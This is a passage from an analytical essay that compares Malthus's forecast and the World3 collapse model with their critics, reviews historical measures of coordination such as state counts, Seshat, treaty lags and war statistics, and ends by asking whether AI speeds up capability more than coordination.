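Two famous forecasts about the fate of societies have, unlike most such theories, been tested against later events. In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus compared the growth of population with that of food. In 1972 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared the growth of population and industry with what the Earth could supply, and warned of a collapse before 2100. Both arguments have the same form as the argument for convergence, in which something grows quickly and whatever has to keep up with it grows slowly or not at all.

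### Population and food

Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* that an unchecked population grows geometrically (by the same percentage in each period), while food grows at best arithmetically (by the same amount). He took his 25-year doubling time for population from the United States, where land was plentiful. He allowed that better farming might double Britain's food in the first 25 years, but thought that nobody who knew about land could expect it to double again in the next 25. He therefore assumed that each later period would add only as much food as the first.

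The table gives his figures as multiples of the starting level, beside the actual growth of world population since 1800.

| Years | Unchecked population | Food | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 16 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 225 | 512 | 10 | 9 |

Malthus argued that hunger, disease and late marriage would keep population from reaching 512 times its starting level. They would hold it down to what the food supply could support, so most people would always live near the minimum needed to survive.

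Malthus's figure for food was not far off. The world has about nine times as many people as in 1800, and each has perhaps a third more calories, so the food supply has grown roughly twelvefold. But it did not grow arithmetically. Food production has more than tripled since 1950, while in Malthus's series it would have risen by about 40 per cent. His figure for population was further off, because people had fewer children as they became richer, although they could have fed more.

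Malthus's conclusion depended on his assumption that food grows arithmetically, for which he had much less evidence than for the doubling time of population. Changing his numbers would not have revealed this. If population doubled every century instead of every 25 years, it would still overtake food after about 410 years, because geometric growth always overtakes arithmetic growth. But if food also grew geometrically, even slightly faster than population, the shortage would never come.

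### Inventors and mouths

The Danish economist Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that population growth makes farmers change their methods. When land is plentiful, they can clear a field, use it briefly and leave it fallow for years. As land becomes scarce, they shorten the fallow period, then weed, manure and irrigate so that they can plant every year. Food supply therefore responds to population.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed that larger populations invent more because they have more potential inventors. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so if each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. Kremer doubted that hardship causes invention, because rising incomes should then have slowed invention, but over most of history the two rose together.

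Kremer combined this with Malthus's assumption that technology limits population. If land accounts for a third of the value of output, technology that is 1 per cent better can support about 3 per cent more people. More people then invent faster, so population growth is proportional to population:

yearly growth rate = k × population

This is faster than exponential growth, because the growth rate keeps rising. Kremer tested the equation on estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990, and found that each extra billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher. Population explained 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. The early figures are guesswork, but the rise in growth rates is too large to be just measurement error. Average growth rose from about 0.04 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 to about 2 per cent in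 the 1960s.

A second test compared places that rising seas had cut off from one another around the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and mainland Australia 0.03. Tasmania, which was much smaller, lacked some of the mainland's tools, and the population of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The larger places had more advanced technology, as Kremer's model predicts.

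However, there are only five cases, and a larger region also has more wild plants and animals that people might domesticate. To reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, Kremer needed a value of k more than six times the one from the historical data. Even then, the model gave the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density.

Feedback of this kind, or coupling, is a reply to Malthus, but not necessarily a reassuring one. If the growth rate is proportional to population, population becomes infinite on a definite date. That date is about 2028 if we start from Kremer's figure of 5.3 billion people in 1990 and assume an annual growth rate of half a percentage point for each billion people.

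In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did a similar calculation and put doomsday on Friday 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026) writes in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the choice of day was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, and that the stated margin of error was five and a half years either way. The curve fitted nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993, when it was already close to absurdity. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that it projected the population would be doubling every five years by 2016.

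Kremer's fuller model explains why the pattern ended. People can have only so many children, so technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, and incomes rise. Once incomes are high enough, people choose to have fewer children. The same process that had sped up population growth for thousands of years therefore eventually slowed it, a change that would have been hard to predict from the earlier pattern, even though that pattern fit the past well.

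### How World3 collapses

The MIT forecast came from a computer model called World3. It was commissioned by the Club of Rome, an informal international group concerned with social and environmental problems, and *The Limits to Growth* presented the results in 1972. The model grew out of work by Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT. Forrester had earlier explained waves of hiring and layoffs in companies as *overshoot*, with managers reacting too late or too strongly to changes in sales (Hayes 2012). He sketched a model of the whole world on the flight home from a Club of Rome meeting.

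World3 tracks *stocks*, quantities that build up or run down over time. The main ones are people, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and persistent pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth. People have children, who have children of their own 15 to 30 years later, and factories produce the machines for more factories. Other loops restrain growth. Food shortages raise the death rate, pollution damages health and harvests, and machines wear out.

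Much of this restraint is delayed. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) lists default settings in which pollution and improvements in health services each take 20 years to have their effect, and ideas about family size take 20 years to adjust.

In the *standard run*, which continues historical patterns without new policies, resource depletion causes the collapse. Miners use the best deposits first, so extraction takes a growing share of industrial capital. In the 1972 model, that share rises from 5 per cent while at least 60 per cent of the resources remain to 50 per cent when only 30 per cent remain. Factories last 14 years on average, so society has to replace about 7 per cent of its industrial capital each year. This takes 23 per cent of industrial output when extraction is easy, and 43 per cent when extraction uses half the capital. Consumer goods take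 another 43 per cent, so at that point only 14 per cent is left for farming, services and any further growth.

Capital then starts to shrink. Farms get less fertiliser and machinery, food production falls, and the death rate rises. Population keeps growing for a while after industry peaks because many people are young and family size adjusts slowly, which makes the eventual fall larger.

### What the critics changed

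A bigger stock of resources only delays such a crisis if use keeps growing. Suppose the Earth holds enough of a resource for 100 years at today's rate of use, and use grows by 3 per cent a year with output. The resource runs out in about 47 years. Doubling the stock adds only 19 years, and even ten times as much lasts only 116. But if each unit of output also needs 4 per cent less of the resource every year, annual use shrinks by about 1 per cent a year. The total ever used then stays below 90 years' worth at today's rate, so the original stock never runs out.

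In *Models of doom*, Cole, Freeman and colleagues (1973) at the University of Sussex made a change of this second kind. They objected that population and capital grew exponentially in World3 while people's ability to find resources and control pollution did not. When they let these abilities improve by about 1 or 2 per cent a year, they found that the collapse was postponed indefinitely. The title of Freeman's chapter, "Malthus with a Computer", fairly compared World3 to Malthus's work.

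The economist William Nordhaus's *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* made a related criticism the same year. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the Limits team, points out that its direct target was Forrester's earlier model, though the criticism plainly applied to World3 too. Nordhaus allowed technology to keep improving, let capital and labour replace scarce resources, and made population growth slow as people became richer. With those changes, the model no longer had to end in collapse. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had taken one relationship between income and births out of context, and that births and deaths behaved much more realistically in the complete model.

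Nordhaus (1992) returned to the debate with a growth model that included limited land and resources. He estimated that these limits slow the growth of income per person by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. If that is right, fairly modest technical progress is enough to keep incomes rising, but they would slowly fall if progress stopped.

Another economist, Robert Solow, argued that scarcity raises prices, which encourages people to use less and look for substitutes. He also expected pollution to bring regulation and taxes. Prices may work well for copper, which somebody owns, but nobody owns clean air, so governments have to act. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, including the cost of untaxed damage, came to 6.4 per cent of world output. Part of the economists' answer therefore depends on the disputed claim that coordination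 capacity grows when it is needed.

### The modellers' reply

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and the other modellers took some account of technology. When they doubled the resources in the standard run, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. They concluded that there are several limits, and that removing one only brings society to the next. They also objected that technology costs money and takes time to spread.

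Their 2004 edition shows how much these objections matter. In the "comprehensive technology" scenario, technology improves by 4 per cent a year from 2002. Without delays, this would have roughly halved pollution per unit of output by 2020. But Herrington reports that emissions in the scenario fall by only 10 per cent by 2020 and 48 per cent by 2040, partly because new technology takes about 20 years to develop and install. The result is a moderate decline rather than a collapse, as the cost of the technology mounts. Only the "stabilized world" scenario, in which people also choose smaller families and limit industrial output, avoids a decline.

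The modellers therefore considered the pattern of overshoot and collapse robust, but not its date. They were partly right. Vermeulen and de Jongh showed in the 1970s that fairly small changes to some parameters could greatly alter World3's path. When Graham Turner repeated such tests in 2013, the paths changed but still ended in overshoot and collapse.

But overshoot also depends on rates. Suppose a population would grow by 3 per cent a year without limits, and its growth slows as it approaches a fixed limit, but only after a delay. If the delay is less than about 12 years, the population settles at the limit without exceeding it. With a longer delay, it overshoots and swings back, and if the delay is more than about 52 years, the swings never die out. If unrestrained growth is 6 per cent, both thresholds halve. A stable equilibrium in a model with instant responses can therefore be misleading,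 as *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) acknowledges about its own result.

Even overshoot doesn't have to end in collapse. In this example the limit stays where it is, so the population can return to it. Collapse happens only if the overshoot lowers the limit, as when farmers exhaust the soil while trying to feed too many people.

### Fifty years of data

Turner compared World3's 1972 scenarios with real data several times between 2008 and 2014, and found that the standard run fitted best. Herrington repeated the exercise with the 2004 version, using ten variables and four scenarios. The table shows how often each scenario was among the closest fits. Ties counted for every scenario involved, and two variables had no acceptable fit.

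| Scenario | What happens in it | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| Standard run with double resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilized world | No collapse | 3 |

Most variables were within 20 per cent of the data in all four scenarios. That is respectable for a model from the 1970s, but it also means the data were not enough to distinguish the scenarios. The pollution collapse and moderate decline scenarios barely differ before 2020. Herrington warns that another year or two of data could change which scenario fits best.

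The parts of World3 that predict trouble are the hardest to check. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) note that the model's growth components can be compared with public data, but its assumptions about non-renewable resources and persistent pollution are hard to check this way. Nobody knows how much usable material the Earth contains, and no single index covers carbon dioxide, plastics and heavy metals.

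Nebel and colleagues used a computer to adjust 35 parameters to fit the last 50 years. The new settings reduced the overall error by 18 per cent from the standard run. They raised most of the peaks and delayed many of them by a few years, but the model still showed a collapse between 2024 and 2030 because resources ran short. The pattern persisted when they changed the initial stock of resources or the weight given to each kind of data.

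Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The labour force participation rate came out at 102 per cent, and the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. The largest change was to the lifetime of industrial capital, which rose from two years to 15, but two years was an odd starting value because the original model had used 14. The fit to food and human welfare became worse. Since the fitting procedure can produce impossible values, it may match past data without representing the causes correctly.

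By December 2026 nothing like a worldwide collapse had happened, although the predicted period has several years left. A newer evaluation, described in the newsletter *Limits to Growth Update*, finds that the original analysis got the direction of the changes right, but that they are coming later and more gradually.

Nebel and colleagues add that their model is valid only for the "rising edge", the period before the peak. During a collapse, people would change how they work, trade and govern, but World3 keeps those relationships fixed. Even if its forecast came true and population and output fell disastrously after 2030, the model could not show whether social order would break down permanently or recover.

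### Which conclusions survived

The table shows what happened to the collapse under each change to the models.

| Change | Effect on the collapse |
|---|---|
| Double the resources | Later, and pollution causes it |
| Refit the parameters to 50 years of data | Higher peaks, with some a few years later |
| Add 4 per cent yearly technical progress, with costs and delays | A moderate decline replaces it |
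| Add limits on family size and industrial output as well | It disappears |
| Let resources and pollution control improve by a steady percentage | It recedes indefinitely |

World3 still produced collapse after changes to the size of the stocks and to many individual parameters, but not after changes that let the response keep growing. Malthus's conclusion likewise holds for almost any population doubling time but fails if food increases geometrically.

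Varying the starting levels is therefore a weak test of the argument that capability will outrun coordination capacity. Better courts or a few extra treaties change the date of collapse, as more copper does in World3. Assuming that coordination grows by 1 per cent a year whatever happens builds the conclusion into the model. A stronger test would let coordination improve in response to danger, then estimate how quickly it would have to improve, how much that would cost and how late it would arrive. If collapse still occurs under all reasonable estimates, there is a real argument for convergence.

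The critics' assumptions need the same scrutiny. The Sussex group removed the collapse from World3 by assuming steady technical progress without the costs and delays that the modellers insisted on. Farming did keep improving for two centuries after Malthus, but in 1798 that was no more guaranteed than the shortage he expected. Even a response that is strong enough in the long run can arrive too late to prevent lasting damage.

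## Whether the two rates can be measured in history

Finding out whether coordination keeps up with capability in the real world requires measuring both and comparing them. The comparison would be difficult even with perfect measurements.

Capability can sometimes be measured as a physical quantity, such as the energy of a bomb. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys buildings about 10 times as far away and across about 100 times the area. If the energy of the largest bomb grows by 3 per cent a year, the area grows by about 2 per cent and the distance by about 1 per cent. Suppose coordination capacity grows by 2 per cent a year on some index. Capability is then growing faster than coordination if we measure energy, equally fast if we measure area, and more slowly if we measure distance,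 even though all three measurements are correct.

Coordination capacity has no physical unit, and taking the square root of any index of it would halve its growth rate. As in the two-rate model, comparing the growth rates of capability and coordination capacity means little until someone ties both quantities to a common effect, such as the yearly risk of disaster.

The two rates are easy to compare in a few fields. Airlines carried roughly 400 million passengers in 1972 and more than 4 billion in 2023, while yearly deaths in airliner crashes fell from more than 2,000 to fewer than 100. Even without an index of either, it is clear that safety improved faster than air travel grew. But this comparison is possible only because planes crashed often enough to count and the industry survived every crash. No such record exists for permanent collapses of civilisation, so researchers have had to look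 for substitutes that leave traces over long periods.

### Counting states

The longest series uses the size of states to measure coordination, since a state of a hundred million people has to get far more people to follow common rules than a village does. In *Size and duration of empires* (1978), the political scientist Rein Taagepera acknowledges that this is a compromise. A state's power matters most, but putting a number on it is "pure guessing". Population is a less direct guide to political importance and still involves a lot of guessing. Area is the least direct of the three, but researchers can measure it on historical maps.

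*Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) counts states in a way that gives large ones more weight. The *effective number* of states is the square of the world's land area divided by the sum of the squares of the states' areas. If four states hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land, the effective number is 3.0, the same as for three equal states. The world's effective number was perhaps a million 5,000 years ago and had fallen to 24 by 1995.

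Some of the fall came in jumps. Before about 600 BC, no empire covered much more than 1.3 million square kilometres. In a roughly circular empire of that size, a mounted messenger could get from the centre to the border in about a week. The Persians then learned to delegate power to provincial governors without losing control of them, and sped up messages with relay stations. Within about a century, their empire covered more than 5 million square kilometres. Another jump began around 1600, and the telegraph later helped to hold the new empires together.

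Measuring by population instead of area gives a lower effective number of states, 15 in 1995, because large states tend to form where people live. Taagepera found that, over the long run, the number by population is roughly the square root of the number by area. On the fitted trends, the effective number halves about every 385 years by area and every 770 years by population. The square-root problem therefore also arises with real data. Over the same 5,000 years, the same states became more concentrated at 0.18 per cent a year by area or 0.09 per cent a year by population, and neither figure is a better measure of the growth rate of coordination.

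The effective number in the population trend had already fallen to about 5 by AD 100. It returned to that level after 1800, then rose again. By this measure, coordination made no lasting progress in 1,900 years, despite the printing press, the telegraph and the United Nations. Much of the pattern comes from China, which had 37 per cent of the world's people in 1800 and 21 per cent in 1995.

The area figures also have problems. Empires often set size records by claiming nearly empty desert, steppe or tundra. *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020), a post on the history blog Book and Sword, warns that the English-language sources available in the 1970s were very Eurocentric, and that later researchers seem to have reused Taagepera's list without checking whether every empire still belongs on it.

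### Dates for a world state

If the number of states keeps falling, it eventually reaches one. The sociologist Hornell Hart suggested in 1931 that the record size of empires might follow an S-shaped curve, and several researchers have since extended such curves to estimate when only one state would remain. Taagepera's 1997 paper reports earlier projections by Raoul Naroll, Louis Marano and Robert Carneiro. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) fitted a curve to the political integration of 289 archaeological cases over 12,000 years in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) give the most recent projections in two chapters of a book, *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* and *How Top States Have Become Larger*.

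| Projection | Trend extended | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Sizes of past empires | Even odds by 2200 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of political units | 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by area | 3800 |
| | Effective number by population | 4300 |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Political integration | Likely by 5000 |
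| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number by area | 3700 |
| | Effective number by population | 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Largest state's area | 4400 |
| | Most populous state's share of people | 5300 |

Taagepera and Nemčok combine their four trends to project a single world state by about the year 4600. They add that "projections are not predictions" and that the number and size of states have often changed thoroughly within a hundred years. Still, they consider a single world state highly unlikely much before 3000.

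The dates are so far apart partly because the trends are so slow. In the 1997 paper, the effective number by population falls by 0.08 per cent a year. If the true figure were 0.07 per cent, the date would move from about 4300 to about 4900. The type of curve matters even more. In the 1978 paper, an exponential curve through the early peaks predicts that the largest empires will cover more land than the Earth has by 2200, while an S-shaped curve predicts that the three largest states will together hold 75 per cent of the land by 3000. Naroll's early date assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years after his prediction.

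A deliberately absurd version of this exercise extrapolates the record for votes cast in a single election. The record has doubled about every 30 years, from some 40,000 votes by Polish nobles in 1573 to 642 million votes in India in 2024, and this trend fits the past quite well. If it continued, the record would reach the projected population of the world around 2150, and everyone alive, including babies, would vote in the same election. World-state projections have more data and better reasons behind them, but a good fit alone would not make them more credible than this one.

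Such forecasts can also assume away the disasters that matter here. *Long-Range Forecasts of Society and Culture* (1999), for example, explicitly assumes that no nuclear war, epidemic or collision with an object from space will kill a large proportion of the world's people before 2050.

A more basic difficulty is that a world conqueror would get a perfect score on this measure. Carneiro argued in his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State* that states arise mainly through war in places the losers can't leave. Villages in the Amazon could flee a stronger neighbour and clear new land, but those in the narrow valleys of coastal Peru had desert on either side, so they had to submit. Wendt expects people to accept a world state because it recognises them as equals, but Carneiro said in an interview that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. By then he thought a world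 state would take hundreds of years, maybe thousands.

Agreements between independent states, on the other hand, don't count at all. The effective number of states by area rose from 9 in 1925 to 24 in 1995, mostly because colonies became independent. This rise looks like a large loss of coordination, even though over roughly the same period countries founded the United Nations and international trade grew from about 5 per cent of world output between the wars to more than 20 per cent by 2010.

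The state-size data may be more informative about domination. The median large state has kept more than half its peak area for 130 years, and Taagepera found no change in this duration over five millennia, even though better roads, ships and telegraphs made empires bigger.

### Scale first, then information

Counting states doesn't show how they work internally. Seshat, a historical and archaeological databank, records the features of hundreds of past societies, usually at intervals of a century. Peter Turchin and colleagues combined 51 of its variables into nine measures, including population, territory, writing and money. A single score for overall complexity captured 77 per cent of the variation, because most of the measures tend to rise together.

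In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) looked for a pattern in the remaining variation using a second score, which accounts for another 6 per cent of the variation. The score is high when a society has a lot of writing, texts and money for its size, and low when a society is large but keeps few records. They ordered 414 observations by overall complexity and took a moving average of the second score. The average fell, rose and fell again.

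Shin and colleagues interpret the two turning points as thresholds. Small societies first grow mainly in size, until they reach a *Scale Threshold*. The paper places Upper Egypt around 3600 BC and Iceland around AD 1000 near this point. Societies then develop mostly through better record-keeping, money and administration. Once they reach the *Information Threshold*, as Susiana in present-day Iran had by about 3000 BC, they again grow mainly in size. Shin and colleagues suggest that societies need better information processing before they can grow much further, and that failing to develop it might help explain collapses with no obvious outside cause.

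If they are right, a society could not keep outgrowing its ability to coordinate, because with poor records it would stop growing or fall apart. In the two-rate argument, by contrast, nothing limits capability. But a society's size isn't the same as its power to do harm, since a state can acquire a dangerous weapon without first growing too large for its record-keeping.

The pattern is nearly universal in the Old World regions in the sample, but not in the six American ones. Writing may be a poor test in the Americas, since the Inca ruled about ten million people and kept their records on knotted cords.

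Shin and colleagues raise two further doubts themselves. The most complex societies look alike in the data, but perhaps only because they already have every feature on a list drawn up for pre-modern states. The data also form two clusters, which other researchers might take for basins of attraction. Shin and colleagues think the clusters are an artefact of combining records that start at different dates and stages of development. For example, if some records begin with villages and others with kingdoms, the combined data can form two clusters even if every society developed smoothly. *The two types of society* takes the opposite view. It looks in Seshat for two large clusters that had appeared in another dataset, and reports that it largely replicates the earlier findings.

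Gaps in the evidence have caused worse problems. In 2019 a paper in *Nature* used Seshat to argue that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had become complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the analysis had treated missing information about such beliefs as evidence that they were absent, and the paper was retracted in 2021. There are few independent checks on Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, found eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat.

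*Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) has the nearest thing to an index of coordination capacity. It plots societies by scale, using three variables, and by "computation", the ability to process information and coordinate activity, using 44 variables for government, infrastructure, information and money. Even with these measures, we can't simply compare the two rates, because improvements in coordination don't come in percentages. A population can grow by 3 per cent a year, but there is no such figure for a society that has a postal service, coins and written laws and then adds a calendar.

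### From discovery to treaty

For modern dangers, researchers can measure how long countries take to agree on a response. The argument for convergence needs this lag to lengthen.

| Danger | Start | Treaty | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | German agents infect horses bound for the Allies, 1915 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 57 years |
| Nuclear testing | First test, 1945 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 18 years |
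| Damage to the ozone layer | Chemists warn about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years |

Whether the lag appears to be shrinking depends on which reasonable dates are used. Countries banned the use of biological weapons in war in 1925, which makes the lag for those weapons 10 years. The lag for nuclear testing is nine years if it is counted from 1954, when fallout from an American test hit Japanese fishermen. Chemists first made CFCs for refrigerators in 1928, so the lag for CFCs could be 59 years.

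A signature also doesn't prove that a country has changed its behaviour. The ozone treaty led rich countries to stop nearly all production of CFCs by 1996. The 1963 test ban moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, but more than half of all nuclear tests took place after that year. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme.

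A longer list of treaties would have a subtler bias. Suppose the lag between discovering a danger and agreeing on a treaty is spread evenly between 0 and 60 years, and this distribution never changes. By 2026, every danger discovered before 1966 has a treaty, after an average lag of 30 years. A danger discovered in 2006 is on the list only if countries agreed within 20 years, so the average lag for listed dangers from that year is 10 years. The average lag would seem to have fallen from 30 years to 10, even though countries were no faster at reaching agreement. A fair comparison has to include the dangers that still have no treaty.

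Even a shorter lag may be too long if the danger grows faster. Over 13 years, a danger that doubles every 50 years grows by a fifth, while one that doubles every year grows more than 8,000-fold.

### Has war declined?

War is a more direct test of restraint between rivals. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the centuries, and pointed to the absence of a world war since 1945. He credited trade, democracy and international organisations, among other causes. If he is right, the decline is evidence that coordination capacity has grown.

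The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested part of this claim in 2018, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. These wars vary enormously in size, and the two world wars caused most of the battle deaths. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk and typical size of wars never change, and found that long peaceful periods like the one since 1945 are fairly common. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

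If wars on the scale of the world wars happen once every 50 years on average, the chance of having none between 1945 and 2026 is about 20 per cent. Statisticians usually want a result that would happen by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, which would take about 150 years without such a war. So even the most peaceful possible record since 1945, with no world wars at all, is too short to show a statistically significant decline.

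A test this weak would also miss many real improvements. If the true rate had halved in 1945, the chance of 150 years without a world war would still be only 22 per cent. Clauset's result is therefore a good reason not to be confident that war has declined, but only weak evidence that it hasn't. In 2020, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård also used 95 wars but looked at wars of all sizes. They reported signs of a change for the better, most likely around 1950.

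The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more pessimistic in *Only the Dead* (2019), finding no long-run fall in how readily countries start conflicts, although the rate dropped after the Cold War, and no sign that wars have become less likely to escalate. He and Pinker disagree partly because they use different units. Pinker often divides deaths by world population, so a war that kills the same number of people counts for less in a more crowded world. This makes sense for measuring one person's risk of dying. Braumoeller divides the number of conflicts by the number of pairs of countries that could have fought, which comes closer to measuring restraint.

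Even an undisputed decline in war might not mean that coordination had improved, because nuclear weapons may simply have made governments afraid to fight. In that case, greater capability has made a world war less likely but much deadlier. If the chance of such a war fell to a quarter of its earlier level but the war would kill ten times as many people, expected deaths would still be two and a half times as high.

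### Paying more for less

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter gives a reason to expect coordination to slow down. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, rules and specialists. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less. Eventually a society has few resources left for the next crisis, and many of its members may be better off if it collapses. Roman emperors, for example, paid for their armies and administration partly by reducing the silver in their coins. The main silver coin was nearly pure under Augustus but contained only a few per cent silver by the late 260s.

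If Tainter is right, counting officials, laws or treaties exaggerates the growth of coordination capacity. For example, if capacity rises with the square root of the number of officials, a government that increases their number by 2 per cent a year gains only about 1 per cent in capacity each year, while its wage bill rises by at least 2 per cent.

Historians can rarely measure what one more official achieved, so they can't easily check when returns on complexity began to fall. Tainter accepts that a new source of energy can support more complexity, as coal and oil did. Societies can also simplify without collapsing. In later work, Tainter described how the Byzantine Empire did so after losing much of its territory in the seventh century, and then recovered.

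*Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* (2007) comes closer to the two-rate argument. It finds that population and resource use have tended to eventually exceed what existing institutions could handle. It describes some societies then falling back to a simpler level, and others developing new technology or larger states and starting again at a greater scale. The gap therefore seems to open and close repeatedly. This pattern would support convergence only if each gap were more dangerous than the last, or if one eventually became impossible to close.

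### Only survivors keep records

Societies that failed early are less likely to have left archives or to appear in a database. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) notes that the Seshat database focuses largely on relatively complex, settled societies. If institutions that coped well lasted longer and left more evidence, the average institution in the record will have coped better than the average institution that existed.

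The bias is complete for permanent disasters. If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to study it, so humanity survived in every history that anyone can read. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" and warned that it could make people underestimate the risk of extinction.

Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for the fact that only survivors can study their own history. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen. The prisoner could never have observed a different result, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, survival is some evidence that the danger was low.

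Even without any correction, the evidence is weak. A civilisation with a constant 1 per cent risk of permanent disaster each year has a 44 per cent chance of lasting from 1945 to 2026. By the usual 5 per cent standard, surviving those 81 years rules out only constant risks above about 3.6 per cent a year. Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis add information, but nobody knows what fraction of such crises would lead to nuclear war.

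History offers evidence against the view that coordination never grows, since countries phased out CFCs and ancient rulers learned to govern at a distance. The secret Soviet weapons programme is evidence against the opposite view, that coordination grows automatically whenever people need it. But we can't tell from history which of the two rates is higher. In the two-rate model, a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the growth of coordination can decide whether a civilisation has any chance of lasting forever. No historical measure is nearly that precise. Even the measured rate at which states have merged halves when it is based on people instead of land. Comparisons within a single field, like the one for air travel, are more promising if the field has small accidents to count before a large one.

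## Whether AI speeds up capability, coordination or both

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has compared political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. AI develops much faster. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely program four years earlier but now write most of the leading AI companies' software.

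In the two-rate model, the outcome depends heavily on whether AI speeds up capability, coordination or both. AI might speed up coordination by helping people reach agreements and check that others keep them. Suppose capability grows at 2 per cent a year and coordination at 2.1 per cent, with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year today. Suppose also that AI changes the two growth rates for ten years, after which they return to their original values.

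| Effect of AI for ten years | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Capability grows ten times as fast | 0.2% |
| Capability grows ten times as fast, coordination five times | 7% |
| Both grow ten times as fast | 40% |

In the second row, the hazard is six times as high after the ten years and then falls by only 0.1 per cent a year.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They measure *AI research effort* by the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work. When they wrote, the computing power used to train the largest models was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year. Together, these trends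 give a gain of more than tenfold a year, which they assume developers could use to run ten times as many copies of an equally good model. The computing power available for running models was also growing 2.5-fold a year, so AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year.

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year and AI research effort by 2,400 per cent, so MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI effort is growing 600 times as fast. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio. AI effort doubles about every 11 weeks and human effort about every 18 years, so AI effort doubles roughly 80 times as often. Even at that ratio, AI would soon do most of the world's research once it caught up with human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this catching up will probably happen within two decades and could well take only a few years.

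To turn effort into progress, they use a formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β at 2.4, because new ideas get harder to find. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 1.25 per cent a year, or about 3.5-fold over a century. For the same improvement to happen in a decade, research effort must roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year after AI catches up, which produces more than 300 years of progress in a decade.

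The formula assumes that thinking can fully substitute for experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic rule, suggested by Trammell, in which growth rises only with the logarithm of effort. If effort rises ten-million-fold over the decade, technology's annual growth rate rises from 1.5 per cent to 19.6 per cent. The rate averages about 10.6 per cent, so even under this rule the decade brings about 70 years of progress, rather than 300, and fewer if ideas also get harder to find.

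MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the gap would widen because human thinking and some institutional procedures wouldn't speed up along with technology. They imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would have made the same decisions sooner if everything, including their thinking, had sped up equally. Because people can't think ten times as fast, the two also imagine technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions have fixed schedules too. American law requires the drug regulator to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may have delayed a Covid vaccine.

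They don't argue that a fast decade would be worse than a slow century. They expect AI advisers to help with decisions, and they want people to build tools for deal-making and collective judgement before the rapid change begins. So they don't rule out the last row of the table, but they think the speed of human thought and institutional schedules will slow coordination.

### Adoption that waits for institutions

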